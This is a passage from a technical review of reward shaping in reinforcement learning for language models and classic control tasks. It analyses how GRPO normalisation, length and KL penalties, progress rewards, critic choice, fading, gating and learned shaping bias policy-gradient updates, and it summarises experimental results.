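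All four surrogates in the table are highest at p = 1, so for a single prompt they have the same optimum as the true reward. They can still change the final model, because prompts share parameters and each surrogate weights the prompts differently. A shaping rule can also move the optimum. Thrampoulidis and colleagues derive one such rule from GRPO's surrogate plus a multiple of the entropy of the outcome, which is highest when correct and wrong answers are equally likely. If the multiple exceeds about 1.5, the sum is highest at a p below 1.

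For one prompt and a large group, GRPO's average update is ∇m/σ, where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, σ is √(m(1−m)), which depends only on m, so the update is the gradient of a function of m. With an added length penalty, two policies can have the same m but different σ, and ∇m/σ is then in general not a gradient. The update still points in the direction that raises the mean total reward, r + F, for that prompt, but its size depends on how much the rewards vary.

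### Normalisation can make a tiny bonus dominate

Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct and half of them earn a bonus of 0.01. The rewards are 1.01 and 1.00, so each differs from the mean by 0.005, and the standard deviation is also 0.005. GRPO divides each difference by the standard deviation, so answers with the bonus get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, as they would with a bonus of 0.0001.

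Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derived the general formula. If every answer earns the same main reward plus k times a bonus b, its advantage is

(b − b̄)/(s_b + ε/k)

where b̄ and s_b are the mean and standard deviation of the bonuses, and ε is a small constant, 10⁻⁶ in their code, that prevents division by zero. Unless k is extremely small, it has almost no effect. The bonus in their experiments could change the reward by at most 0.05, so it could never make a disfavoured answer score higher than a favoured one. But that limit doesn't restrict the advantages in a group whose answers all agree.

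In a mixed group, k does affect the advantages. If four of the eight answers are correct and two of those earn the bonus of 0.01, those two have advantages of 1.01 and the other two correct answers have advantages of 0.99. The difference is 0.02, a hundredth of the difference in the unanimous group.

This makes the bonus more influential as the model improves. All eight answers to a prompt are correct less than 1% of the time at p = 0.5, but 43% of the time at p = 0.9. These groups would have no effect on the model without a bonus, but adding one means they train it entirely on the bonus, however small the coefficient.

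Gwak and Ritter trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 30 competition problems. They rewarded answers that agreed with the group's most common answer, which requires no reference solutions, and added a bonus based on how the model's uncertainty varied along the answer. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 25.5% without a bonus, 26.0% with a random bonus and 27.6% with the uncertainty bonus. In a separate statistical analysis, they estimated that the uncertainty bonus gained only about 1.2 points over either alternative, and both 95% confidence intervals include zero. Their clearest gain, 1.9 points, came from supervised training on correct answers, which doesn't use normalised advantages.

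Length penalties are especially prone to this effect. *DLER* (2025) describes how developers usually add the penalty to the correctness reward before computing the group's advantages. An example in *DRPO* (2025) has six answers, three of them correct. The penalty lowers the correct answers' rewards from 1 each to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The advantage of the longest correct answer falls from 1 to −0.17, so the model learns to avoid it. The update does follow r + F here, because the designer chose a penalty large enough to put that answer's reward of 0.2 below the group's average of 0.255.

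A smaller penalty would solve that problem in a mixed group, but the higher the accuracy, the smaller the penalty has to be. With 15 correct answers out of 16, a correct answer gets a negative advantage if its penalty exceeds the group's average penalty by more than 0.0625. With 16 out of 16, any above-average penalty makes the advantage negative. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) therefore requires only that a correct answer of average length not get a negative advantage, and acknowledges that even this can fail when every answer is correct.

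The same cancellation occurs when every answer is wrong. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) shows that the slope of the length penalty then drops out of the advantage. As the lengths of two answers converge, the difference in reward shrinks as fast as the standard deviation, so the advantages stay at +1 and −1, while the advantage per token of difference in length grows without limit. The paper's proof, which uses this case, is therefore wrong to conclude that the advantage itself grows without limit. The paper's remedy is to penalise only correct answers. Groups of wrong answers then get no signal, but groups of correct answers are still affected.

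### KL penalties and entropy bonuses

Developers often penalise a model for moving far from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance as the average of log(π/π_ref) over the current model's own answers. Training code estimates it from sampled tokens. With x = π_ref/π for the sampled token, two common estimators are

K1 = −log x
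K3 = x − 1 − log x

Both estimators have the correct average, but they don't always produce the correct gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared placing each one in the reward with placing it in the loss. An estimator in the reward multiplies the score, like any other shaping term. When the estimator is in the loss, the software differentiates it directly and ignores how the policy affects which tokens the model samples.

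A choice between two tokens shows how much this matters. Suppose the reference model gives each token a probability of 0.5 and the current model gives the first token 0.9. A penalty should lower the 0.9. The third column gives the average update to the first token's log-odds for a penalty coefficient of 1, and the last column gives the outcome in training runs by Shah and colleagues.

| Estimator | Placement | Average update | Training |
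|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | −0.20 (correct) | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | +0.20 | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | −0.40 | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the average gradient is zero, so the penalty adds only noise. With K3 in the reward, the penalty pushes the model further from the reference. The penalty is 2.39 for the rare token and 0.14 for the common one, so the model learns to use the rare token even less. K3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular, pushes the model toward the reference but follows the gradient of a different divergence, the one from the reference model to the current one. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) calls this regularisation incidental and warns that it doesn't behave well in general, especially when the two models are far apart.

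Shah and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. Placing K1 in the loss made the Qwen model unstable at two of the four coefficients they tried and the Llama model at three. Placing K1 in the reward, the only placement with an unbiased gradient, led to better accuracy both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data.

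A penalty in the loss also doesn't count against an earlier token that led the model into a passage far from the reference. A penalty in the reward does, if the advantage uses full returns. If the critic has learned only the checker's reward and λ is below 1, the penalty's effect on the earlier token is multiplied by γλ for each token of distance, like that of any other shaping term.

Entropy bonuses, which keep the model's output distribution from narrowing too early, usually go into the loss too. The gradient of the entropy at a state equals the average of the score times −log π(a|s). An entropy bonus in the loss therefore has the same average effect as a shaping reward of −log π(a|s) that counts only toward the advantage of the token that receives it. It raises the entropy at the states the model visits, but doesn't train the model to reach states where the entropy is higher.

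### Progress rewards

The progress reward of Setlur and colleagues is the clearest case of a deliberate step-level bias. It adds the change in a second model's chance of success to the weight on the current step, and no later term cancels it. Their objective averages progress over the states that the previous policy visited, so its gradient omits a step's effect on later progress.

Setlur and colleagues argue that this bias helps because the checker's reward gives every step of a failed answer the same negative weight, including a good first step that came before the mistake. The second model, called the prover, can reward the good step if that step makes the prover more likely to finish correctly.

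This works only if good and bad steps affect the prover's chance of success differently. A weak prover fails from nearly every state, while a strong one succeeds from nearly every state, even if the last step only restated the question. In both cases progress is close to zero, so the update is nearly the same as with outcome rewards alone. Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding each step with a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in it, and the model learned only to rephrase the question. They recommend a best-of-K prover, which samples K answers from the model and keeps the best. If a step raises the model's chance of success from 2% to 5%, it raises a best-of-4 prover's chance from about 8% to 19%, an increase more than three times as large. If the model's chance rises from 90% to 95%, the prover's barely changes.

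Their theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement from one update, assuming exact values and a tabular softmax policy. The bound rises with the variance of the prover's advantages across the model's possible steps, and falls when those advantages conflict with the model's own. Checking for this conflict resembles the earlier test of whether the bias points the same way as the true gradient.

In experiments with Gemma models, progress rewards raised accuracy by 11 percentage points over the starting model at 2 billion parameters and by 15 at 9 billion. The models needed about a sixth of the samples to match the accuracy of training on outcomes alone. The smaller model was the better prover for both sizes, even though the models in training soon surpassed it.

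Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested progress rewards on a task that the starting model never solved: finding a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. With a prover that also never succeeded, every progress reward was zero. Provers that solved 65% and 85% of the problems gave non-zero rewards on about half of the steps or more, but the model still never found a correct path, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. On an easier graph, which the model initially solved about 20% of the time, progress rewards worked, as did the other methods they tested.

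Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that their provers were too unlike the model. The failure may partly reflect their implementation, which they had to write themselves because no official code was available. The method could also fail because, when no answer is correct, the true advantage is zero everywhere and the progress reward makes up the entire update. Nothing in the update then corrects the model if steps that would help the prover do not help the model. Training on a mixture of these graphs and easier ones solved the task with outcome rewards alone.

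Chen and Pang (2026), in *Residual Advantage*, give a teacher model a similar role. Each token's bonus measures how much more the teacher favours that token than the student does, compared with the student's other options. They subtract the answer's average bonus from each token's bonus and add the result to the checker's advantage, so the average advantage in each answer stays the same.

Unlike a valid baseline, the bonus can still bias the gradient after Chen and Pang subtract its average. If the first of two tokens gets +1 and the second −1, the average is zero, but the update still makes the first token more likely and the second less likely. The average also depends on later tokens, which the current token can influence. Chen and Pang acknowledge that their bonus can change the gradient and can outweigh the checker's advantage on a single token.

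The bias was useful in tests with two student models, two training algorithms and three mathematics benchmarks. The bonus improved all 24 average scores compared, and mean accuracy rose by 1.7 to 3.6 points. The teacher was a larger model that remained more accurate on average than every student, so moving the students towards its choices was likely to help.

### A clipped bonus that preserves the sign

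Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, add a bonus after computing the advantage, but limit its size. The bonus is based on the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally for each token. One part measures how many different directions these vectors cover, and the other how quickly that number grows during the answer. The method compares both with recent training averages and combines them into a signal Φ between −1 and 1. (This Φ is not a potential.) The new advantage is

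Â = A + min(max(Φ, 0), |A|/κ)

with κ = 2. The bonus is never negative and never exceeds half the size of the advantage. A positive advantage is therefore multiplied by a number between 1 and 1.5, and a negative one by a number between 0.5 and 1.

Without the limit, giving every token the whole answer's bonus would train the model on r + max(Φ, 0) whichever reward the critic had learned. The limit ties the bonus to the original advantage, so an answer with a negative advantage never gets a positive one. A unanimous GRPO group keeps advantages of zero, so the bonus can't become the only training signal, as it does in the example with eight correct answers. If each answer's probability could change independently, and the update multiplied it by an exponential of Â, a small step would still raise the true return, because the change in return is proportional to the average of ÂA, and Â and A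 always have the same sign.

The guarantee fails for language models because they share parameters across prompts. Suppose 55% of prompts need a short answer and 45% need a long one, but a single parameter sets the probability q of a long answer for all of them. The best policy always gives short answers and is correct 55% of the time. Suppose also that long answers always earn the maximum bonus and short ones earn none. At q = 0.5, GRPO's advantages are +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. The bonus changes them to +1.5 for correct long answers and −0.5 for wrong long answers. The gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers therefore shrinks from 2 to 1.5 on prompts that need short answers and grows to 2.5 on the others. Because 0.45 × 2.5 is greater than 0.55 × 1.5, the update now favours long answers. No advantage ever changes sign, but the model settles at q = 0.8,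 where its accuracy is 47%.

Huang and colleagues tested the bonus with two base models on 15 mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy with one answer per problem.

| Model | Algorithm | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GRPO | 41.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | PPO | 40.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 57.7% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 57.9% | 59.0% |

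All the averages rose, but some individual scores fell. The largest gain was 21.4 points, for Qwen on a set from the 2024 Chinese college entrance exam. Scores on that set change in steps of about 7.1 points, which suggests it has 14 questions and that the gain amounts to three of them. Ordinary GRPO had lowered Qwen's score there from 42.9% to 14.3%, and the bonus brought it back only to 35.7%. Llama's score on the same set fell by one question with GRPO and rose by one with PPO. Gains were generally larger when the model could make many attempts at each problem. In that setting, the average success rate with GRPO rose by 3.2 points for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen.

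### PPO clipping makes baselines matter

PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of answers. To keep the policy close to the one that wrote them, they maximise

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A)

for each token, where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it, and ε is often 0.2. If A is positive, the token stops contributing once ρ exceeds 1.2. If A is negative, it stops once ρ falls below 0.8. The sign of the advantage therefore determines which limit applies.

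On the first update from a batch, ρ is 1 and clipping has no effect. After that, even a pure baseline can change the average update. Suppose an action with a reward of 1 has a probability of 0.1, and the only other action has a reward of 0. The true advantages are 0.9 and −0.1. Clipping stops samples of the better action from contributing to the update once its probability reaches 0.12. But samples of the other action have a negative advantage, so PPO keeps lowering that action's probability from 0.9 until it reaches 0.72. The better action can therefore rise to 0.28 before the model samples a new batch.

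With a true-reward critic and λ = 1, potential-based shaping with a potential of −1 in this state adds 1 to both advantages. The better action still reaches its limit at 0.12, but the other action's advantage is now 0.9, so the update pushes that action's probability back up whenever it falls below 0.88. The better action therefore can't rise above 0.12, and learning from rare successes is much slower. Subtracting 1 from both advantages would leave the better action's maximum probability at 0.28.

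PPO's clipping limits how far a token's probability can rise when its advantage is positive and how far it can fall when its advantage is negative, so a shaping term that changes the sign also changes which limit applies. This happens, for example, when a length penalty makes a correct answer's advantage negative. The bonus of Huang and colleagues avoids this because it never changes the sign. The surrogate rewards of Thrampoulidis and colleagues are exact only when the model makes a single update from each batch, because clipping then never takes effect.

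## Ways to remove or limit the bias, and what experiments show

The bias arises because a critic trained on the true reward does not predict future shaping rewards. The most direct fix is to add that prediction. Other methods leave the critic unchanged and adjust how much shaping reward the actor receives, or for how long.

### Adding a forecast of the shaping

The simplest change is to train the critic on r + F. A designer who still wants an estimate of the true value can keep V_r and train a second critic, V_F, on the shaping terms alone. The second critic has its own TD error:

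δ^F_t = F_t + γV_F(s_{t+1}) − V_F(s_t)

The actor's advantage is then the GAE sum of these errors plus the usual GAE sum for r. If both critics are exact, the expected total equals the advantage under r + F for every λ.

Using separate critics for the true and shaping rewards requires learning a second value function, often as an extra output of the same network. The designer can then change the shaping weight k at any time, because the correct critic for r + kF is V_r + kV_F. A single critic trained on the sum is out of date whenever k changes.

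If the shaping rewards come from a state potential Φ that is zero in terminal states, V_F equals −Φ and doesn't have to be learned, but the designer could get the same result by removing the shaping.

For any other F, matching the critic to the advantage makes the actor maximise r + F instead of r. In the loop task, the actor then looped forever and received no true reward. Matching the two makes the update consistent, but it can't correct a badly chosen bonus.

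Separate value estimates are common in exploration research. Random network distillation (RND; Burda and colleagues, 2018) rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, and the original implementation estimated the values of this bonus and the game reward separately. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, using PPO on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. They didn't compare separate critics with a critic for r alone, so their results don't show how much the choice of critic matters.

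### Raising λ

With complete episodes and λ = 1, state potentials cancel regardless of which reward the critic has learned. Values of λ slightly below 1 are much less effective than their closeness to 1 suggests. At γ = 0.99, the total weight on future potentials is 0.83 for λ = 0.95, 0.50 for λ = 0.99 and 0.09 for λ = 0.999. At λ = 0.999, the estimate for the true reward has almost the full variance of a complete return.

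Only the shaping needs the higher λ, however. The designer can use

Â_t = Σ_{l≥0} (γλ)^l δ_{t+l} + Σ_{l≥0} γ^l F_{t+l}

with the usual λ for r and full returns for F. For a state potential, the second sum is exactly −Φ(s_t) on every complete episode, so it adds no noise from later events. It also gives the actor no guidance, for the same reason.

Other shaping terms get full weight, and the actor follows the gradient of J_{r+F}. The average update is the same as with a matched critic. This requires no second network, but the updates carry all the randomness of future shaping terms. A designer who worries about repeated bonuses may prefer a low λ for F, because a low λ limited the damage in the loop task.

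The argument for this remedy is algebraic. Neither study isolates the effect of λ, because Forbes and colleagues kept it fixed, and Pham and colleagues varied it in their simulations only together with six other settings.

### Fading the shaping out

Behboudian and colleagues proposed policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES) after they found the flaw in learned potentials. A PIES agent learns action values Q_r from the true reward alone and a second set, Q_F, from the advice. When it isn't exploring, it takes the action with the highest Q_r + ξQ_F. The weight ξ falls linearly from 1 to 0 over C episodes, after which the advice has no effect on the agent's choices.

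The PIES agent still learned the shortest route on the two-by-two grid when advised to move away from the goal. With good advice, it learned faster than an unshaped agent, both there and on two larger tasks, a 20-by-20 grid and balancing a pole on a cart. But Behboudian and colleagues tuned C to the advice, setting it on the small grid to 5 episodes for the bad advice and 50 for the good. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't tune C this way. They also tested only good advice on the larger tasks.

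Fading is easier in PIES agents because they have no separate actor. They store the advice apart from Q_r, so setting ξ to zero removes it at once, whereas an actor has already built the shaping into its parameters and must unlearn it. In a controlled test by Pham and colleagues, a strong, misleading bonus that never faded left the agent with a progress score of −0.81, compared with 0.995 without shaping. When the bonus faded over 40 updates, the agent recovered to 0.990. On Atari, where the bonus was mostly harmless at its usual strength, fading made almost no difference to the median score.

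An actor could copy the separation in PIES. Let its action probabilities be proportional to

exp(h_θ(s,a) + ξU(s,a))

where U is the advice, and train θ on the true reward alone. The advantage then contains no shaping, so with an exact critic the update follows the gradient of J_r for the policy in use, whatever the value of ξ. The advice only changes which actions the agent tries. The drawback is that the policy changes as ξ falls, even if θ doesn't, so h_θ must learn to supply whatever good choices the advice was supplying.

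Fading can also remove a bonus that the agent still needs. Forbes and colleagues applied the PIES schedule to the RND bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, so that the bonus reached zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. Forbes and colleagues attribute the early success to a smaller bonus than RND's default, not to the fading. The guarantee for PIES covers which policy is optimal once the bonus is gone, not whether the agent will keep finding rewards without it.

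### Converting a bonus into a safe form

Another group of methods keeps the bonus but changes it so that the optimal policy stays the same. Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) lets the agent collect any bonus during an episode and takes the whole amount back at the last step. Generalised reward matching (GRM) allows earlier repayment, for example D steps after each bonus:

F′_t = F_t − γ^(−D) F_{t−D}

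Any amounts still owed fall due when the episode ends. The proofs require that a bonus not depend on later actions.

Both methods rely on the actor's update counting the repayment in full. With a true-reward critic, the repayment arrives D steps after the bonus and shrinks by (γλ)^D, while the formula enlarges it only by γ^(−D). Far from the end of an episode, and apart from a baseline, the shaping contribution is therefore

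(1 − λ^D) B_λ(s,a)

where B_λ is the contribution of the original bonus. At λ = 0.95, 5% of the bias remains when D = 1, but 90% remains when D = 45. Under PBIM, actions far from the end of a long episode keep almost all of it. These conversions need a matched critic or full returns.

Forbes and colleagues used separate critics, but the conversions still failed on Montezuma's Revenge. PBIM must divide the repayment by γ raised to the episode length. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of up to 4,500 steps, this can multiply the early bonuses by more than 10¹⁹. In single runs of each version of PBIM, the agents almost immediately learned to stand still. GRM worked best with the shortest delay tested, D = 1, but both of its versions scored significantly below ordinary RND in ten runs each (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031).

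Their own method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), adjusts a bonus only when it would change the verdict on an action. It needs estimates of the true advantage A_r and of the bonus's TD error δ^F. In the terms used here, the rule is:

- If A_r is negative and A_r + δ^F is above −ε, lower the bonus until the sum equals −ε.
- If A_r is zero or positive and A_r + δ^F is negative, raise the bonus until the sum is zero.
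- Otherwise, leave the bonus alone.

Here ε is a small positive number, 10⁻⁷ in the experiments. An action that is worse than the policy's average under r therefore stays worse than average under the combined reward. Unlike PBIM and GRM, the method works in tasks that never end and allows the total bonus to depend on the agent's actions. The proof assumes exact values and a learning algorithm that converges only to policies that no single change of action would improve. For approximate critics, Forbes and colleagues give only a brief argument that the error stays bounded.

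The loop task shows how the rule can slow learning. With exact critics, ADOPS cuts the looping bonus from 0.2 to just under 0.1, the level at which looping and going are equally attractive. "Go" remains the better action, but its lead is only ε/p, where p is the probability of choosing it. At p = 0.5 the lead is 2 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.18 without any bonus, so an ordinary gradient step would hardly move the policy towards "go". Normalising advantages would enlarge the difference again, along with any noise.

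Forbes and colleagues ran each of three versions of ADOPS 20 times on Montezuma's Revenge. All three ended with higher scores than PIES (p < 0.0001 for each). The best version, ADOPES, phases the adjustment in during training because the critics' estimates are poor at the start. It also beat ordinary RND (p = 0.038). Correcting for testing three versions would raise the p-value to about 0.11, so the advantage over RND is plausible but not secure, and it comes from a single game.

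### Switching the shaping on only when it helps

A gate compares the shaping with the true reward during training and blocks the shaping when the two conflict. As before, let g be the gradient of J_r and b the shaping bias. An ideal gate includes b only when g·b is positive, so a small step always raises the true return at least as fast as it would without shaping. The return therefore never falls, as it can without the gate, and the actor can stop only where g is zero. In the example with two indistinguishable junctions, the gate would close when the probability of turning left reached 0.5, and the robot would settle there, at the best policy, instead of at 0.6.

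But the gate also blocks shaping that lowers the return now but leads to a better policy later. The robot that started by turning right 20% of the time needed such a bonus to find the better route. And if the agent has never found a reward, g is zero and the gate stays closed, just when an exploration bonus would be most useful.

Pham and colleagues built a practical gate that applies their bonus only when a running estimate of the covariance between the bonus and the task-reward advantage is positive. In the ten-step task with a corrupted ranking, the ungated bonus cut the success rate to 5.3%. With the gate, the rate was 85.1%, about the same as without shaping.

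Another experiment used 1,000 randomly generated tasks with delayed consequences. When past episodes were ranked correctly, the bonus raised success by 13.0 percentage points without a gate and 12.5 with one. When the ranking was reversed, the bonus lowered success by 5.7 points without a gate and 0.1 with one. The remaining harm arose because this gate checked only the immediate bonus. A gate that used the exact propagated bonus eliminated the harm in these tasks.

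The Atari results are less clear. The table gives the median score over ten games, as a percentage of the human level, for three matched pairs of runs and their average.

| Training | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without the bonus | 152.6 | 152.3 | 123.0 | 142.7 |
| Bonus without a gate | 156.6 | 109.1 | 174.1 | 146.6 |
| Bonus with the gate | 167.3 | 151.1 | 161.9 | 160.1 |

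The gate prevented the large loss on the second seed but reduced the gain on the third. The average improvement over plain PPO is 17.4 points, but with only three seeds, a paired t-test gives p ≈ 0.27. Results on individual games were also mixed. On the first seed, the gated agent reached 655% of the human level at Frostbite, compared with 208% without the bonus, but lost 95 points at Kangaroo.

In a simulated cyber-defence task, the ungated bonus improved the average return against one attacker from −15.31 to −14.80. The gate removed this gain because the estimated alignment was too close to zero to tell whether it was positive or negative. Pham and colleagues also analysed a more cautious gate, which opens only if the estimate exceeds its margin of error. This protects against opening the gate wrongly but rejects useful shaping more often. These agents' critics learned the shaped reward,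 so none of the tests measures how well a gate controls the bias that arises when the critic learns the true reward.

### Learning the shaping from the true reward

A gate is either open or closed. A designer can instead train the weight of the shaping, or the whole shaping function, to raise the true return. The simplest version looks one update ahead. If the actor moves from θ to θ′ = θ + η(g + kb), the effect of the weight k on the true return is

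dJ_r(θ′)/dk = η ∇J_r(θ′)·b

This is again the inner product between the true gradient and the bias, so the weight rises when the two agree and falls when they conflict. Gupta and colleagues note that most earlier methods for learning rewards differentiate through the policy updates in this way, often through only one or a few of them. Methods that use so few updates may miss effects that appear only after many. Some of the earlier methods learn an intrinsic reward from scratch, without a designer's bonus.

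Gupta and colleagues' own method, BARFI, looks at where training ends. An inner loop trains the policy on a learned reward

φ₁(s,a) + φ₂(s)r(s,a) + φ₃(s)F(s,a)

and an outer loop adjusts φ to raise J_r at the resulting policy. At that policy the inner update Δ is zero. Differentiating this condition shows how the policy would move if φ changed:

dθ/dφ = −H⁻¹ ∂Δ/∂φ

where H is the derivative of Δ with respect to θ. Multiplying by ∇J_r gives the gradient for the outer loop. The method assumes that the inner loop converges and that H is invertible. An approximation avoids computing the inverse, so that memory and computation grow only in proportion to the number of parameters.

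The same calculation works with a true-reward critic, because it doesn't require Δ to be the gradient of anything. In the loop task at λ = 0, if the bonus of 0.2 is multiplied by a weight k, the true return falls by 0.22 per unit of k at k = 1, so the outer loop lowers the weight. The slope becomes zero at k = 0.5, where the bonus is 0.1 and the actor always chooses "go". Lower weights give the same true return. To choose among such solutions, BARFI adds a preference for rewards that work with a low discount factor, because these give the agent quicker feedback.

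Gupta and colleagues tested bonuses for imitating a good or a bad policy on CartPole, a pole-balancing task with a top score of about 500. On the mountain car task, where the best score is about 1, they tested one bonus for pushes that build up energy and another for high speed, which is only partly useful.

| Bonus | BARFI | Bonus simply added | Potential-based version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, good policy | 487.2 | 498.9 | 9.0 |
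| CartPole, bad policy | 475.5 | 9.0 | 500.0 |
| Mountain car, energy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Mountain car, speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in every case, and it lost little performance when the simple sum already worked. In the last column, good advice ruined performance on CartPole and bad advice produced a perfect score. This happened because Gupta and colleagues used the bonus as an action-dependent potential and did not add it back in the actor's step. The shaping therefore penalised the recommended actions, as uncorrected look-ahead advice does.

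On a grid with a reward of 100 at the goal and a bonus of 50 for entering the centre, BARFI learned to turn the bonus into a penalty, which removed the incentive to circle through the centre. It also trained a simulated cheetah to run with an effort penalty four times the usual size, while the baselines made no progress.

BARFI's inner loop used REINFORCE, which relies on full returns, so these experiments test whether BARFI protects against badly chosen bonuses but not whether it corrects the bias that bootstrapping adds. But Gupta and colleagues prove that a flexible enough learned reward can compensate for other faults in an update, such as the omission of γ^t. In principle, such a reward could also offset the bias from a true-reward critic.

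### Teams with a shared reward

Multi-agent methods often pair a central critic with individual rewards, but the critic doesn't always learn the team's reward. In the team version of the advice method by Xiao and colleagues, each agent has its own critic, which learns that agent's reward plus its shaping advice, so the critic's reward matches the one used in the advantage. Xiao and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks with sparse rewards, in which agents move around a plane. When up to six agents had to spread out over landmarks, agents without advice failed to cover even some of them, while agents with action-dependent advice learned to cover them all. Advice made little difference when several predators chased one prey.

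Li, Xie and Lu (2022), in *Difference Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, come closer to a true-reward critic. They start from MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams in which every agent shares one critic and gets the same advantage. To separate the agents' contributions, they subtract part of the reward that the team would expect if agent i had chosen its action at random from its own policy and its teammates had acted as they did. Call this expected reward r̄_i. The agent's advantage is

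Â_i = Σ_{l≥0} (γλ)^l [r_{t+l} − β^(l+1) r̄_i(t+l) + γV(s_{t+l+1}) − V(s_{t+l})]

where β lies between 0 and 1. They compute the critic's target as MAPPO does, which implies that the critic learns the team reward. The notation leaves some doubt, because the TD error in the target could also be the adjusted one.

If the critic does learn the team reward, the subtracted terms are shaping that it ignores. The first is a harmless baseline, because r̄_i(t) doesn't depend on the agent's own action. The later terms do cause bias, since the action can influence future rewards. They discourage an agent from steering the team towards states where rewards are high. With the paper's settings of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, their total weight depends strongly on β:

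| β | Total weight on later terms |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 4.96 |
| 1 | 15.8 |

The results fit this pattern. In a game with 16 agents and 16 steps, where no action affects what happens later, there is no bias, and higher values of β worked better. In three formation tasks, β = 1 learned quickly but usually finished below β = 0.95, and even below β = 0. On the StarCraft battle maps, β = 1 was unstable and scored poorly. The best values were 0.6 on the hard maps and 0.3 on the hardest.

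Li and colleagues give a second reason for the failure at β = 1. The method needs a learned model of the reward to compute r̄_i, and the model is less accurate in complicated games. Their experiments, with five runs per setting, can't separate the effect of the model's errors from the effect of the bias.

The next table also includes two methods introduced earlier.

| Method | Reward the critic learns | Reward in the actor's advantage |
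|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Each agent's reward plus its advice | The same |
| LIIR | Team reward in one critic, team plus individual reward in another | Team plus individual reward, with the second critic |
| Li and colleagues | Team reward, on the likelier reading | Team reward minus a share of r̄_i |
| Bui and colleagues | Team reward learned from preferences | A local reward for each agent |

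LIIR uses its team-reward critic to train the individual rewards so that they raise the team's return. It combines a matched critic for the actor with an outer loop like Gupta and colleagues'.

### Measuring the bias in a training run

A few measurements that take little compute can show whether a true-reward critic is causing trouble. GAE is linear in the reward, so training code can compute the advantage for r and the discounted sum of shaping terms separately and log both. A shaping part that is the same for every action does no harm even if it is large, so its average size is a poor guide. The designer can instead fit a small network to predict the shaping part from the state and action, measure how much its predictions differ between actions in the same state, and compare that spread with the differences in the true advantage.

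Multiplying each part by the score and averaging gives estimates of g and b. Their inner product indicates whether shaping currently helps or hurts the true return. The two estimates should come from different halves of the batch, because shared samples introduce shared noise, which can shift the inner product away from its true value even when that value is zero. If g and b have similar lengths and the angle between them is close to 180 degrees, this suggests that the actor has settled at a biased policy, where b = −g.

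The measurement must match the update the code makes, because normalising the shaped and unshaped advantages separately can make the estimated sign useless. In a sampled study by Pham and colleagues, dividing both advantages by the same scale raised the share of correct signs from 51.2% to 88.0% with batches of 2,048 samples. In another test, with a weaker bonus, they directly estimated the difference between the two normalised updates and got the sign right in 95.3% of cases.

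To help identify the cause, the designer can recompute both parts of the advantage from the same stored experience at several values of λ, without retraining. If the critic is accurate, the average true part hardly changes, so a clear change points to critic error. The shaping part should change whenever later shaping matters. For the delivery robot with a bonus of 3 in the right-hand room, only the shaping part would grow with λ, and the designer would see the reversal at λ = 2/3.

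Full training runs with and without shaping, at the same set of λ values, can confirm the effect on the final policy. The unshaped runs serve as a control, because λ also changes the variance of the updates and the influence of critic error. If the true return falls at some λ only in the shaped runs, the shaping is the likely cause.
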